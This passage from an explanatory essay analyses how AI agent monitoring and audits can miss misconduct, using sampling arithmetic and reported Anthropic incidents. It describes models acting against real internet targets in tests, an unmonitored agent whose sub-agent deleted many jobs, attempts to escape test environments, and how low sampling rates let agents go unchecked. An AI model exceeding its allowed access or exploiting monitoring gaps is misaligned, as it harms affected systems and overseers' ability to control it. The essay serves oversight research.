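Low coverage and blind spots therefore need different remedies. Suppose the company in the example has its monitor read a random quarter of the 10,000 changes. The monitor will miss about three-quarters of the recognisable bad changes because it never read them, and the company can fix this by paying for more monitoring. But however many changes the monitor reads, it will find none of the 50 in its blind spot. To find those, the company needs people (or a different kind of checker) to read changes that the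 monitor has passed.

Anthropic seems to monitor most heavily where it expects the most risk, which is sensible, but its expectations were wrong in an important case. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. The main ones came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which ran one challenge 122 times in late July and saw models act against real targets on the live internet in ten of those runs.

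The effect of a 0.2% sampling rate depends on whether the monitor samples whole runs or single requests. If it samples whole runs, it has about a 2% chance of reading at least one of ten bad runs. If it samples single requests and each run contains 300, it has about a 45% chance of reading at least one request from a given run. However, that request may be a harmless step, and the monitor would have to judge it with little information about the earlier steps.

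Some of Anthropic's agents were not monitored. In one incident, an employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Less conspicuous harm might have gone unnoticed.

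Companies can also have outsiders look for weaknesses in a monitoring system. Anthropic had a METR researcher spend three weeks on its pipeline. The researcher found several weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) announces that offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of agents based on the company's frontier models. The post gives no new sampling rates, so "covers" could mean anything from reading all of this traffic to reading one request in 500. Anthropic previously monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automatic reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. When a model tries to escape its test environment, a classifier now blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

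The same post reports that Anthropic's automatic checks flagged faulty training environments (the simulated tasks that a model learns from), but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use for longer. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Although the flags concerned environments rather than agents' actions, the episode supports GovAI's request for the share of attacks that reviewers escalate, because a pipeline that sends every attack to a person will still fail if the person dismisses some of them.

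### Reading only the flagged transcripts

Two of Anthropic's retrospective reviews were on the scale of a national tax authority's work, and each left a gap that readers of the headline result could miss.

The first involved contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but that the classifiers did not run on the contractors' traffic until April 2026. The unfiltered traffic came to about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people. The setting that disabled the classifiers had also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the transcripts it still held. Excluding transcripts from deliberate tests, the model flagged 62, and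 the company found no concerning misuse in them.

This was a search for misuse by people instead of misconduct by agents, but the sampling problem is the same. A careful reading of all 62 can show how many of Sonnet 5's flags were false. Estimating how many harmful exchanges Sonnet 5 passed would require transcripts from the unflagged pool, and drawing more at random from the flagged ones wouldn't help.

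Random audits of that pool would not have helped much either. Suppose one contractor had 500 harmful exchanges. If people read a random 3,000 of the 133 million, they would have about a 1% chance of opening one of the 500. A planted test of Sonnet 5 would have been more informative. Anthropic offers the reassurance that meaningful help with a weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks, which is a reason to score by campaign. A checker that recognises only 5% of harmful exchanges would flag at least one of 100 harmful exchanges more than 99% of the time, provided its misses are independent. If it always misses one kind of request, it will flag none of them, however many there are. A planted test could reveal that as long as it included that kind.

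### Searching the wrong list

The other review was Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models. In July 2026 the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found another set from tests with internet access that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

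Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. The wider set included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, as well as training environments and the logs of agents started by other agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

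The July search failed because its list was incomplete. A bad transcript that isn't on the list has an inclusion probability of zero, so the company could have audited all 141,000 listed transcripts by hand and still missed the fourth incident. The 3/*n* bound and every weighted estimate apply only to the list auditors sample from. A company should therefore check its list against a separate record, such as its computing bills, before relying heavily on the results.

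The wider search found all four known incidents again, which served as a small planted test. But a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic's staff also knew about the four when they designed the search, so it may do worse on kinds of incidents they have not seen.

The first scan set aside about 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed. Serious incidents are probably far too rare for a random sample of these to include one, but internet access is much more common, and a person can check a transcript for it quickly. If the scan had overlooked internet access in one transcript in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including an example. Auditors can learn more from a random sample by checking for a common precondition instead of the rare harm. A company with coding agents could do the same by checking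 whether agents had access to passwords they did not need.

The incidents also illustrate why GovAI asks for the time to detection. US Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter that the earliest incident known at the time, from April, went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The January incident, discovered later, had gone undetected for about seven months, the longest known delay. These figures tend to be too low because they cover only incidents that someone has found.

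The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites the episode as evidence against Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would probably reveal serious misbehaviour. He counts 141,006 runs with unintended internet access that the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The objection is fair for the monitoring of evaluations, which Anthropic says its earlier work had missed, but weaker for ordinary coding agents, where coverage was much higher.

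### Figures to ask for

An outsider judging an audit scheme should ask for the figures in GovAI's five recommendations and for the results of random audits of unflagged actions, which the recommendations don't include. The next table shows the answers the example company might give for one year, with the top 160 changes each week counted as flagged.

| Figure | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Actions in the period, their unit, and the share the monitor read | 520,000 single code changes, all read |
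| Human audits, by how the company selected them | 8,320 targeted, 2,080 random |
| Bad actions found in the targeted audits | 1,248 |
| Random audits of unflagged actions that it drew, finished and found bad | 2,080 drawn, 2,080 finished, 20 bad |
| Estimated residual rate, with 95% interval | 1.0% (0.6% to 1.5%) |
| Planted changes that ranked high enough for a targeted audit | 66 of 100 |
| Planted changes that auditors recognised, out of those they opened | 16 of 20 |
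| Time from a bad action to its discovery | Median nine days, longest five months |
| Changes to the agent, the monitor or the selection rule | New agent in March, monitor retrained each quarter |

Counts are better than percentages, because a reader can work out the interval from "16 of 20" but not from "80%". The number of audits drawn matters as well as the number finished. If the company had drawn 2,080 random audits and finished 1,500, the unfinished 580 might be the long and confusing cases, which could easily be worse than the rest. The company should also break the figures down by type of work, since an average over all traffic can hide a surface with 0.2% coverage.

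In the table, 66% of the planted bad changes ranked in the top 160, but the estimate for real ones, based on a year of random audits, was only about 20%. The most likely explanation is that the planted changes are easier for the monitor to recognise than the agent's actual misconduct. Outsiders can use this comparison to check whether a company follows GovAI's fifth recommendation, that synthetic attacks should resemble real ones, but only if the company has done enough random audits to find some real cases.

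Fear of helping agents avoid detection is a poor reason to withhold the results of random audits, because an agent that knows the company audits 40 unflagged changes a week still can't tell which 40. The fear is more reasonable for a surface with 0.2% coverage, where publishing the sampling rate would tell agents that they are unlikely to be checked. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of its report. A company can show such sensitive figures to an outside reviewer in confidence. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. A reviewer with such access should draw the random sample itself, from a list it has checked for gaps, rather than rely on the company's sample.
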